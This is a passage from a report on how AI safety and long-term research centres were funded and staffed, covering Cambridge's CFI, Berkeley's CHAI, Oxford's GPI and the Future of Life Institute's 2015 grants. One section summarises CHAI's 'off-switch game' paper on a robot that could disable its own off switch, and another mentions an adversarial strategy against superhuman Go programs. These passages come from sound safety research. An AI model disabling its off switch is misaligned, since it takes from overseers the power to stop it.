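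Glasgow also suggests that the university add one doctoral studentship for every £1 million awarded. A £10 million centre would therefore have ten students. At the 2025–26 rate of £25,786 per student per year, they would cost about £770,000 over three years or £1.03 million over four. A university might also waive fees for some international students, provide administrators' time and charge less for its facilities. Glasgow tells its applicants to warn partner universities that they will have to contribute at similar levels.

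Overheads could cost far more. At the British rates used earlier, indirect costs and office space for ten researchers come to between £648,000 and £805,000 a year. If the Trust paid none of this, CFI's host universities would have to spend £6.5 million to £8.1 million over the ten years to support a £10 million award.

One advantage of the arrangement for the researchers is that a university must decide before applying whether to subsidise the centre and release its leaders from other duties. FHI never had a firm agreement of that kind with its faculty.

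### How many researchers £1 million a year employs

At an assumed full cost of £100,000 per post, £1 million a year pays for ten posts. The number of posts varies considerably with the costs the grant has to cover. The second and third rows use the 2025–26 postdoctoral costs given earlier.

| What the grant covers | Yearly cost of one post | Posts for £1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed full cost | £100,000 | 10 |
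| A postdoc's salary, tax and pension | £50,501 to £61,363 | 16 to 19 |
| The same postdoc with overheads | £115,332 to £141,909 | 7 or 8 |

If the Trust paid no overheads and CFI spent the whole grant on postdocs, the second row is the closest to what it could afford. But CFI also needed an executive director and money for meetings and travel. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected about ten new postdoctoral posts, shared among Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. He thought most would start in April 2017, more than two years after the competition opened. Price later counted ten projects, most of which employed at least one postdoc. This suggests six or more postdocs, consistent with the original plan.

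According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*, CFI had at least eight academics above postdoc level in Cambridge in May 2026: two directors, an associate director, an associate professor, a university assistant professor and three assistant research professors. The total is close to ten, but it is a count of people, not hours. The academic director also helps to run the Institute, and some of the others run degree courses. Student fees may pay part of their salaries, so it is impossible to say how many of these posts still depended on the Trust.

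The grant also lost value as costs rose. If CFI received £1 million a year and its costs grew by 2.5% a year, the tenth payment would buy about a fifth less than the first. A centre in that position has to shrink slowly or find other income well before the grant ends.

### From catastrophic risk to benefits and harms

According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, CSER studies and tries to reduce risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. When the University of Cambridge (2015) announced CFI, it promised research on the "opportunities and challenges" of AI. Price described CFI's mission as ensuring that people make the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades.

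CFI defined its subject by a technology rather than, as CSER had, by an outcome to avoid. It therefore had no reason to study engineered viruses or asteroids, but it could study anything important about AI, whether or not it threatened anyone's survival. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that safe and beneficial AI in the long term would be at CFI's core, but that its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of a nearer-term problem.

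Price explained the difference to the Templeton World Charity Foundation by comparing AI with a self-driving car. A car's designers, he said, know it should travel safely from A to B. People want AI to be safe too, but they have very little idea where B is, so they also need to think about which future they would like. Some critics asked how anyone could study the future of intelligence without knowing what intelligence is. Price replied that researchers could start from what it does, and treat it as whatever lets humans do so many things that gorillas and chimpanzees cannot.

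The competition gave the applicants good reasons to broaden the subject. A centre devoted to catastrophic risk from AI would have looked much like FHI, and like part of CSER at the same university, which would have been awkward in a contest for something without an equivalent. A wider subject also suited the Trust's wish for new combinations of disciplines. The change was probably sincere as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the foundation that it would be "completely irresponsible" to talk only about the risks of powerful technologies. He had also helped organise a January 2015 conference that led to an open letter calling for research on AI's benefits as well as its threats, which thousands of AI researchers eventually signed.

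CFI gained collaborators who might have avoided a centre that studied human extinction. Zoubin Ghahramani, a leading machine learning researcher, became deputy director, and the projects ranged from aligning AI with human values to studying the stories people tell about AI. The centre could also advise governments on present-day AI. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research with getting AI governance into the remit of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and says that CFI researchers contributed to a parliamentary report and to American and European strategies. A university has reason to present its influence generously, however, and FHI's governance team also did well with a narrower subject.

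*The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, published by the University of Cambridge, lists topics such as transparent algorithms, automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI, injustice and democracy. Human extinction is not among them, although the university still quotes Hawking's remark that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Counting the whole £10 million as funding for existential risk research therefore overstates the amount. The right share is uncertain because some projects address both present-day problems and existential risk. For example, a method for understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions could help a patient today and make a much more powerful system safer later.

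Very little of this money would otherwise have gone to CSER. The Trust wanted to fund a new centre, and nothing suggests it would have funded the expansion of an existing one. CSER more clearly lost some of Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, because they were setting up CFI while they also had to replace the CSER grants due to end in 2018. They may have thought this worthwhile, since CFI brought at least some long-term funding to AI safety research.

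### Degree courses and a shared institute

CFI began teaching before CSER did. By November 2023 its master's course in AI Ethics and Society was entering its fourth year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Its students included lawyers, artists and journalists, as well as people from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. CFI had also just started an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. These courses probably had a larger market than one on human extinction would have had, because many employers already had to make decisions about AI.

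The same month, Cambridge opened the Institute for Technology and Humanity to bring three centres together in its School of Arts and Humanities: CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which develops AI systems as well as studying their effects. The philosopher Stephen Cave became the Institute's director. He is also CFI's academic director, and now shares the Institute role with Anna Korhonen, a computer scientist who directs CHIA.

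The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes itself as a home for the centres and an "umbrella structure", so each keeps its own name and subject. Its leaders come from the centres, an arrangement FHI did not have with its host. The Institute is still under the School, but the centres are less likely to have to justify hiring an engineer to work with philosophers.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity has since appointed six academics with teaching duties, two for each centre. Its staff at CFI now include Dorian Peters, an assistant professor in ethical design, and Lucius Caviola, an assistant professor in the social science of AI. CHIA advertised for two assistant professors to lead its new master's and doctoral courses, but ELLIS's *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)* shows that both jobs were fixed-term rather than permanent.

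### The end of the ten years

Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped in 2015 that a ten-year grant would persuade talented people that they could have lasting careers in the field, and that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) could add longer-term funding later. Some did find lasting careers. CFI tells job applicants that former staff have gone on to tenure and other positions at Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford. It does not say how many others left for less secure work or no work.

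CFI reaches its tenth anniversary in October 2026. By May of that year, Rachel Adams had become its executive director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* describes her as the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, so she already had experience of running an organisation in the field. FHI was one of CFI's original partners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), but Cambridge now names only Imperial and Berkeley as partner sites. FHI's closure in 2024 is a likely reason.

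In September 2026, Cambridge was still inviting donors and companies to provide resources for CFI. Companies are an obvious source of funding for research on AI's benefits, and Google has already become CHIA's first funding partner, as the student newspaper Varsity reported. But corporate funding is more difficult for a centre that also studies AI's harms, because its researchers may have to criticise the firms that pay them. The Leverhulme Trust's funding did not raise this problem, because the trust had no product to defend.

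The Trust's next competition opens in February 2027, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, but CFI is unlikely to win further funding from it. Smith (2017) reported in *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding* that a new centre in the second round could not duplicate work already under way on a similar scale. C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre, repeated the rule in *Restricted Call*, a notice to its members about a later round. If the rule still applies, Cambridge would find it easier to win money for a new centre than to renew CFI.

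## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

Berkeley, one of CFI's partner universities, announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI. FHI, CSER and CFI each needed a host that would accept researchers from several disciplines, whereas CHAI developed within a large computer science department around Stuart Russell, a tenured professor whose post the university already paid for. Donors could therefore spend most of their money on doctoral students, postdocs and support staff.

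### From textbook author to founder

Russell came to Berkeley after finishing his doctorate in 1986 and once chaired the department. He is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, written with Peter Norvig. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), CHAI's account of its first four years.

*New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes Stuart Russell as an increasingly strong advocate for AI safety research. He had co-chaired the conference in Puerto Rico that produced the 2015 open letter on AI's benefits and dangers. In spring 2016, months before the centre opened, he and his colleague Anca Dragan taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI". The course drew in at least one doctoral student, Jaime Fernández Fisac, now a professor at Princeton.

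Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers assume to be complete and correct. He proposes instead a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but stays uncertain about what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

One of CHAI's early papers, "The off-switch game" (2017), applies this to a robot that could disable its own off switch. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Acting at once has an expected value of zero. If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off whenever the action would do harm, the expected value is

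½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Russell acknowledges that the result fails if the robot becomes wrongly certain of what its owner wants. The paper is about losing control of a machine, but it uses ordinary computer science methods and appeared at one of the main AI conferences.

### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of his plans from the start.

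Russell already had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but had committed most of it or soon would. The largest sum, $1.5 million over ten years, came from the Leverhulme Trust and was presumably Berkeley's share of the CFI grant. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because the competition was fierce and Russell did not intend to announce a centre without substantial new money. The bid probably failed, since CHAI later reported that its funding came mainly from gifts.

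Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and would let people already in the field spend more time on it. It also thought that a well-funded group at a major university might establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. The funder had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres.

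The other reason was Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and thought he communicated well and had a good reputation among his colleagues.

The grant page lists no reservations, which is unsurprising because Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication. On the page, Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good. Open Philanthropy's grant provided little more than half of that spending, so the forecast depended partly on other donors.

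### Later grants

Open Philanthropy has remained by far the largest donor. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the renewals on its website. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a small supplement, and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a much larger renewal. The totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds come from EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

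| Source | Date | Sum | Period or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | By August 2016 | About $340,000 | Russell's own research and students |
| DARPA, a US military research agency | By August 2016 | About $280,000 | Russell's own research and students |
| Leverhulme Trust | By August 2016 | About $1.5 million | Ten years |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years, to launch the centre |
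| Open Philanthropy | November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years, for students and postdocs |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five-year renewal |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By June 2022 | Nearly $780,000 | Support for the centre |
| Effective Altruism Funds | By June 2022 | Over $120,000 | Support for the centre |

Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to $17.7 million. In June 2022, EA Forum put Open Philanthropy's total at just over $17.1 million. The difference is probably because Good Ventures changed the 2021 figure in April 2024. About 95% of the funding EA Forum counted came from Open Philanthropy.

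The 2021 renewal was worth about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the founding grant but only a third of the $7 million Russell had once hoped to spend. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers.

### What the department already had

CHAI belongs to the Berkeley AI Research Lab, a much larger group that had professors, doctoral students and a building before CHAI existed. Several of CHAI's professors sit on the lab's admissions committee. By 2020, according to Russell, the committee was seeing more applicants who mentioned the centre, and a record six new doctoral students joined that autumn to work with him and Dragan. Unlike FHI, CHAI rarely had to hire from outside its host's discipline, because most of the people it wanted were computer scientists.

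The department also gave the work a route into ordinary journals and conferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit also based in Berkeley, had conjectured that two programs able to inspect each other's code could establish mutual trust and cooperate. The proof was hard to make rigorous enough for peer review. Andrew Critch began it at MIRI and finished it at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

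Russell wanted AI researchers in general to adopt his approach, not just what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences. A doctoral student could work on AI safety and still leave with a publication record that any computer science department would recognise. This addresses much of Currie's worry about junior researchers.

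Some research satisfied both audiences. In 2023 CHAI researchers and their collaborators published a method for beating superhuman Go programs. Russell (2023) says in *Progress Report* that no human would fall for the strategy it uses. The result interests machine learning researchers because a famous type of system failed, and it is also a warning against trusting a system just because it usually performs well.

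### How much full-time work

Seven professors joined Russell on the founding grant. Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, and the others were at Cornell and Michigan. They had their own research programmes. Abbeel, for example, worked on robot learning. He also spent part of 2016 and 2017 at OpenAI.

In 2020 the centre had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics, around 30 doctoral students and postdocs, and 5 staff. If, as a guess, each investigator gave it 10% of their time and each affiliate 2%, the two groups together would supply the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time researchers. The 30 junior researchers could supply far more, but not all of their work was about AI safety.

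Russell counts 33 of the 44 papers that former student Dorsa Sadigh had written since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, and 12 of Fisac's 21. Applied to 30 people, those shares give a rough estimate of about 17 to 23 FTE. That is probably too high, because Russell chose these two as likely to make substantial contributions to the field, and doctoral students also take courses and teach.

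Open Philanthropy paid for only part of this. Its two active grants in 2020 came to about $1.2 million a year, or $40,000 for each junior researcher if none of it went to staff. Fellowships, teaching jobs and the professors' other grants presumably covered the rest. A donor to CHAI could therefore influence more research than it paid for, as long as the professors kept choosing students and topics that suited the centre.

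The headcount is hard to follow after 2020. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeats the earlier figures word for word, although it also announces eight new graduate students and eight new affiliates.

### Where the doctoral students went

Five CHAI students completed doctorates and took jobs in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The 2022 report gives the number as six, but it includes Karthika Mohan, who had been a postdoc at the centre before taking a job at Oregon State University (CHAI, 2021). Four more students completed doctorates in the year to April 2023.

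CHAI's *Our People* gives jobs for 15 former doctoral students. The table adds two from the 2023 report, Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad.

| Destination | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | 4 | Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon |
| Postdoctoral post | 1 | Berkeley |
| Companies | 7 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta |
| AI safety organisations | 5 | FAR AI, METR, Center for AI Safety |

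Two former postdocs, Mohan and Erdem Bıyık, also became assistant professors, bringing the number of faculty members to six. Four out of 17 doctoral students is a far higher share than the three or four in a hundred who get permanent university posts in Britain. But American assistant professors still have to earn tenure, and a centre's own website may leave out people with less impressive jobs. Some entries are old, and at least one of the 15 may not have finished the degree.

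The centre also cannot take full credit for its best-known alumni, because Sadigh, Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had all started their doctorates by 2013, three years before CHAI opened. Hadfield-Menell's career is still good evidence that the discipline had begun to accept the subject. Russell believes Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university hired as a professor after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. Rohin Shah is a clearer example of what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. He came to Berkeley to study programming languages, switched to AI safety in his fourth year, and went on to work on it at DeepMind.

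Most of the others left universities. Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Vael Gates took postdoctoral posts before Gilbert moved to a company and Gates to an AI safety organisation. Leaving may be good for AI safety, since companies build the most powerful systems, but it means a doctoral programme produces fewer future supervisors than its number of graduates suggests.

### The centre in 2026

In September 2026 CHAI listed ten faculty, three staff, six researchers and seven research fellows, not counting its current doctoral students. These numbers do not equal the number of full-time posts. Critch is a part-time researcher who spends most of his time running a company, and the executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also manages outreach for the wider AI lab. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside charity, employs Russell's assistant, who works at the centre. The list is also partly out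 of date, since it still gives one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

The centre has continued to add people. The writer Brian Christian, a long-standing affiliate, says he became a research fellow in 2026. In January, Berkeley advertised a full-time research scientist post paying $124,200 to $156,000. The appointment was for one year, and any extension depended partly on "continuation of appropriate funding" (UC Berkeley, *University of California, Berkeley Jobs*, 2026).

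Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant was due to run out that same month, and it is unclear whether the funder has renewed it. If it has not, CHAI would be unlikely to close as FHI did, because the professors would keep their jobs and current students could look for support through the department. The postdocs and research scientists would be most at risk of losing their jobs.

### Depending on Russell

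Five of the seven research fellows work under Russell, who was also a large part of Open Philanthropy's reason for funding the centre. He has less time for it than his title of faculty director implies. Since 2022 he has also directed a second Berkeley centre, on ethics and science. He reports hundreds of talks and media appearances in the year to spring 2023, along with meetings with governments on several continents. These probably helped the cause, but they left him less time to supervise.

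When he retires, the department can hire someone with different interests. Two of the professors who have joined CHAI since its founding, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work mainly on healthcare, inequality and public health. Their work is useful to a centre concerned with AI's effects on people, but neither is an obvious successor to lead research on controlling very powerful machines.

Russell has tried to spread the work beyond Berkeley. The fourth edition of his textbook, published in 2020, explains the risks of the standard model and includes much of CHAI's technical work, so students elsewhere can learn about the subject. CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to more than 200 in 2023. Just over half of those at the 2020 workshop said it had led them to make significant changes to their work, though this was self-reported and attendees had come by recommendation.

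The centre also hoped that its alumni and affiliates would start similar groups at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Toronto. Former students with faculty posts are the strongest part of this plan, because they can train their own students after Russell has gone. Groups elsewhere can also depend on one person. In 2020 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and several colleagues at Toronto were preparing a proposal for an AI safety institute costing $12 million to $24 million. Hadfield has since moved to Johns Hopkins.

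Even with a wider network, CHAI still depends on computer science. Professors in the field need papers that reviewers like and students who can find jobs, and both needs may push them towards making AI more capable. Russell thought most AI researchers were unlikely to give up the standard model until they had convincing evidence that his alternative could replace it in practice. CHAI planned to supply that evidence with better recommendation systems, digital assistants and household robots.

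## The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which also housed FHI, to study how someone with limited resources can do the most good. Open Philanthropy supported both institutes, and for much of the time they shared a building. But GPI's founders wanted ordinary philosophers and economists to take up their questions, so they aimed to publish in the leading journals and hired people with standard qualifications. GPI kept growing after the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring, but it closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI.

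### Founding

Michelle Hutchinson did much of the work of setting up the institute. When 80,000 Hours (2017) interviewed her that December, GPI was already advertising three jobs. The interviewers compared the plan with the rise of neoliberalism, whose leaders had invested heavily in training academics to develop their ideas. Through GPI, academics would similarly test and improve the ideas of effective altruism, which might then spread gradually through society.

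Hutchinson and the philosopher Hilary Greaves were running seminars at FHI by February 2018, according to a University of Oxford list of talks. The faculty announced the new institute on 6 April in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (University of Oxford, 2018). Greaves, the first director, was already a professor in the faculty.

Three donors paid for the launch, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million. Shamil Chandaria, an investor, committed £1 million for the institute's long-term stability. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which the university said had "secured" several core posts, including those of Greaves, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

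A million pounds alone could not have made these three posts permanent. At Oxford's 2025–26 rates, one professor and two associate professors cost £256,000 to £306,000 a year before overheads, so the money would last three or four years. If it were invested as an endowment and 4% were spent each year, it would provide £40,000 a year, roughly half the cost of one associate professor. The university may have paid part of the cost, but it did not say so.

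### Longtermism as an academic subject

By the end of 2018, GPI had chosen longtermism as its main subject. Greaves (2020), in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020*, describes this as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now. In "The case for strong longtermism", she and MacAskill defend the more exact claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the option with the best expected results overall is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very distant future.

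Suppose a donation lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8 expected lives. If another 8 billion people would live in each of the next thousand centuries, it also saves 8,000 expected future lives, and so looks much better than a charity certain to save 100 people today.

Several of the best objections came from GPI's own staff. Christian Tarsney examined the worry that effects on the far future are almost impossible to predict. In the example, if the donor has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right about the distant effects, the expected number of future lives falls from 8,000 to 0.8, and the charity is clearly the better choice. Mogensen questioned whether people are obliged to choose the option that is best for the far future, even if it is also the best overall. David Thorstad, who arrived in 2020, argued that longtermism holds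 in fewer decisions than its supporters suppose.

These disagreements made longtermism look like any other subject in philosophy, where one person defends a thesis and colleagues attack it. They also suggest that the donors did not insist on agreement. Donors and researchers were still close. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy, later wrote a GPI working paper with Teruji Thomas, a researcher there. The paper examines a serious difficulty for longtermism, the risk of letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide everything, so it did little to promote the view.

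Preventing extinction is only one way to influence the far future, and GPI also studied charitable giving and animal welfare. As with CFI at Cambridge, only part of its funding paid for research on existential risk.

### Seeking recognition

GPI published a research agenda to show academics elsewhere which questions it considered open. In September 2019 it began posting working papers, which other researchers can read and criticise before a journal accepts them. The research was more collaborative than most philosophy. *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2019* (Greaves, 2019) states that every researcher worked on at least one project central to longtermism, and that many papers had more than one author.

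Journals were slow to publish the results. The 2019 report summarises five working papers. Three of them appeared in journals in 2022 or 2023, and one is still a working paper on the institute's final publications list. A journal had asked for revisions to the fifth, "The case for strong longtermism", by 2020, but it eventually came out in 2025 as a chapter in a book that Greaves co-edited. A postdoc on a four-year contract could easily have to apply for their next job before their best paper from the current one was in print.

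GPI also spent a lot of time on academics outside Oxford. In summer 2019, the second year of its early-career programme, 14 researchers came for up to eight weeks to work on a topic from the agenda, often one they had never studied. The pandemic stopped the programme in 2020, but 26 people took part online the following summer. The institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* also lists eight senior visitors that year, one doctoral scholarship each in philosophy and economics, and an essay prize for master's students. GPI was also preparing a book on longtermism, and outsiders had agreed to write 29 of its 33 chapters.

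In the same update, GPI warned that this approach could make its research too "ivory-tower", following the interests of mainstream academics and neglecting people who had to decide where to give. It planned to talk more to effective altruists about which questions mattered in practice. FHI had faced a similar pressure from grant committees in its early years. GPI had donors who would pay for the research it wanted to do, but its researchers still needed journals to accept their papers.

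### Grants and staff

Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes the first grant, for three early-career fellows without tenure, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* records a second grant to hire more such fellows. Open Philanthropy's published list of grants ends in October 2023.

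| Award | Sum | Period or use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 | Five years, to build the first team |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career fellows |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 | Four years of general support |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 | Two years of general support |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 | Operating costs |

The six awards total about $17.6 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre at Berkeley. Private donors gave more at the start, contributing £3 million to GPI by autumn 2019, compared with £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy. They gave another £0.6 million over the following year.

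In pounds, the awards total roughly £13.8 million, close to the single £13.3 million grant that FHI received in 2018. At the full costs used earlier, that would pay for 13 to 16 postdocs throughout GPI's seven and a half years. GPI had 15 full-time researchers in late 2021, so it seems to have hired at about the rate its grants allowed, whereas FHI left much of its money unspent. Smaller awards every year or two were probably easier for the faculty's administrators to handle. But they left GPI without any published grant longer than five years, though it said in 2021 that it knew what it wanted to have helped bring about in fifty years' time.

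### Philosophers and economists

GPI's philosophers won recognition from their discipline. The institute's final publications list includes nine papers by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, three of the most selective journals in the field.

It is much harder to tell whether the papers led to permanent posts. GPI's closing statement does not say where its philosophers went. The best-documented move is that of a psychologist, Lucius Caviola, now an assistant professor at Cambridge's CFI. MacAskill and Mogensen were already associate professors when GPI opened, so their posts are not evidence of how GPI affected younger researchers' careers.

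Economists joined GPI later than philosophers and in smaller numbers. In 2019, everyone on the research team who had a doctorate was a philosopher. GPI's first two economics postdocs, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, started in autumn 2020, about two years after the first philosophers. Between then and January 2022, five philosophers joined as postdocs.

GPI tried to attract economists from the beginning, but its founders knew far more philosophers, and Oxford's philosophy department was stronger than its economics department. Economists may also have been put off by having a philosophy faculty as their employer. GPI's job advert for a Senior Research Fellow in Economics offers a four-year contract in the Faculty of Philosophy, in partnership with the Department of Economics. An economist who took it would later need other economists to value the work.

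GPI had more success with economists who stayed in their own departments. They made up 61 of the 179 outside participants in its three workshops of 2020–21 and gave 23 of the 48 outside presentations. GPI's publications list includes three papers in two leading economics journals, *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, all by affiliates with posts elsewhere. These economists might have written the papers anyway, so GPI cannot take much credit for them, but affiliates can go on studying the subject after the institute has closed.

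The closing statement lists 14 placements, all from GPI's predoctoral programme, which employed young economists before they began a doctorate. They include two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and one each at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. These are impressive destinations, but most of the 14 presumably went there as doctoral students, and it will take years to find out whether they become professors who work on longtermism or turn to other subjects.

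### The closure

In November 2024, the Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) appeared alongside new agendas for philosophy and economics. They gave more attention to AI and to the possibility of conscious machines. The institute invited researchers to get in touch about working together, but it closed eight months later.

The closing statement gives the date but no reason. It says that interested researchers will continue many threads of the work, and offers email updates about any future project with the same mission. Oxford seems to have published no explanation, although it issued a short statement about FHI. In its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), 2025), the charity that shared offices with both institutes says only that they have "ceased operations".

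Money may have been part of the reason GPI closed. By late 2024 it was harder to raise than before. The four-year grant from June 2021 would have ended in June 2025, a month before the closure, if its term began when it was awarded. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)* records a grant that would have ended the previous summer. But neither of the 2023 awards has a published end date, GPI had other donors, and its final accounts are not public. A funder may have declined to renew, or GPI may have decided not to ask.

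GPI was also losing an organisation that handled some of its money. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)* shows that Open Philanthropy paid that year's first grant through Effective Ventures, which decided in November 2023 to turn its projects into separate organisations and eventually close. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun as a team at FHI, successfully left Effective Ventures in November 2024, as did 80,000 Hours in March 2025. GPI could probably have managed without Effective Ventures too, because part of its last award went through the university, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)*.

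Greaves stepped down as director in 2022. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, was on leave from the University of Toronto and resigned for personal reasons around the time the new agendas came out. Adam Bales, a philosopher who had joined in 2021, was to be acting director. The lack of a permanent professor to lead the institute might have made the faculty less willing to keep it going, but there is no published evidence that it did.

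There is no public sign of a quarrel with the faculty like the one over FHI. Greaves thanked the faculty in 2019, and GPI later added a psychology team. A review like the one the university cited for FHI might also have covered GPI, but without a statement from the university this is a guess.

### Comparing the two institutes

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Size | About 40 staff at its peak | 15 full-time researchers in late 2021 |
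| Main disciplines | Philosophy, computing and several sciences | Philosophy, then economics and psychology |
| Known grants from Open Philanthropy | More than £16 million | About £13.8 million |
| Recruitment in 2021 | Frozen, with occasional exceptions | Two philosophers started, with another due in January |
| Official reason for closing | A review of how Oxford organises research | None published |

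The difference in recruitment between GPI and FHI is the best evidence that GPI's conventional manner helped. Both institutes belonged to the same faculty, depended heavily on the same donor and studied some of the same questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* thought many of GPI's papers would have made just as much sense coming from FHI. Both also moved to Trajan House in 2021, so distance from the philosophers cannot by itself explain why the faculty treated them differently.

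But the two institutes differed in more than where they published. GPI was smaller, consisted mostly of philosophers and had an Oxford professor as its first director. It probably also made less work for the faculty's administrators, which may have mattered more to them than papers in *Noûs*. Comparing only two institutes can't establish how much each difference mattered.

GPI had good relations with the faculty, but it lasted less than half as long as FHI. Like FHI's, its posts were for research only, and Open Philanthropy had intended from the start to fund untenured fellows. A faculty can respect such an institute and still have no reason to pay its staff when the grants end. Journal articles help their authors find jobs elsewhere, but they do not create lectureships, which a degree course like CSER's might.

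## Grants, fellowships and faculty posts for individual researchers

GPI and the other centres each needed a university willing to house a whole team. A donor can avoid most of that trouble by paying researchers wherever they already work. This funding can get work started within months and reach people no centre employs, but most of it runs out within a few years.

### The open letter and Musk's gift

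In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity that later helped pay for CSER's director, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories, along with the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, and added that he agreed.

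Musk was worried about AI before the letter. A chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) shows that in October 2014 he guessed AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. The signatures probably persuaded him that respectable researchers would take the money and use it sensibly. Pueyo also mentions a less flattering interpretation, that Musk wanted to head off public hostility to AI before it hurt the industry, but this is a guess about his motives.

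The signatures also helped to attract applicants. The call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), begins with the letter and states that the competition's purpose is to support the research the letter described. A computer scientist who wanted to apply could therefore show a sceptical head of department that leaders of the discipline had asked for this work.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the competition on 22 January and paid the winners just over seven months later, on 1 September, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). CSER had taken almost three years to go from its announcement to its first postdoc.

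### How the competition worked

Researchers had less than six weeks to send a first proposal. About 300 applied, asking for a total of roughly $100 million, according to *AI grant results* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Expert reviewers chose roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, and in July FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight of the original applicants.

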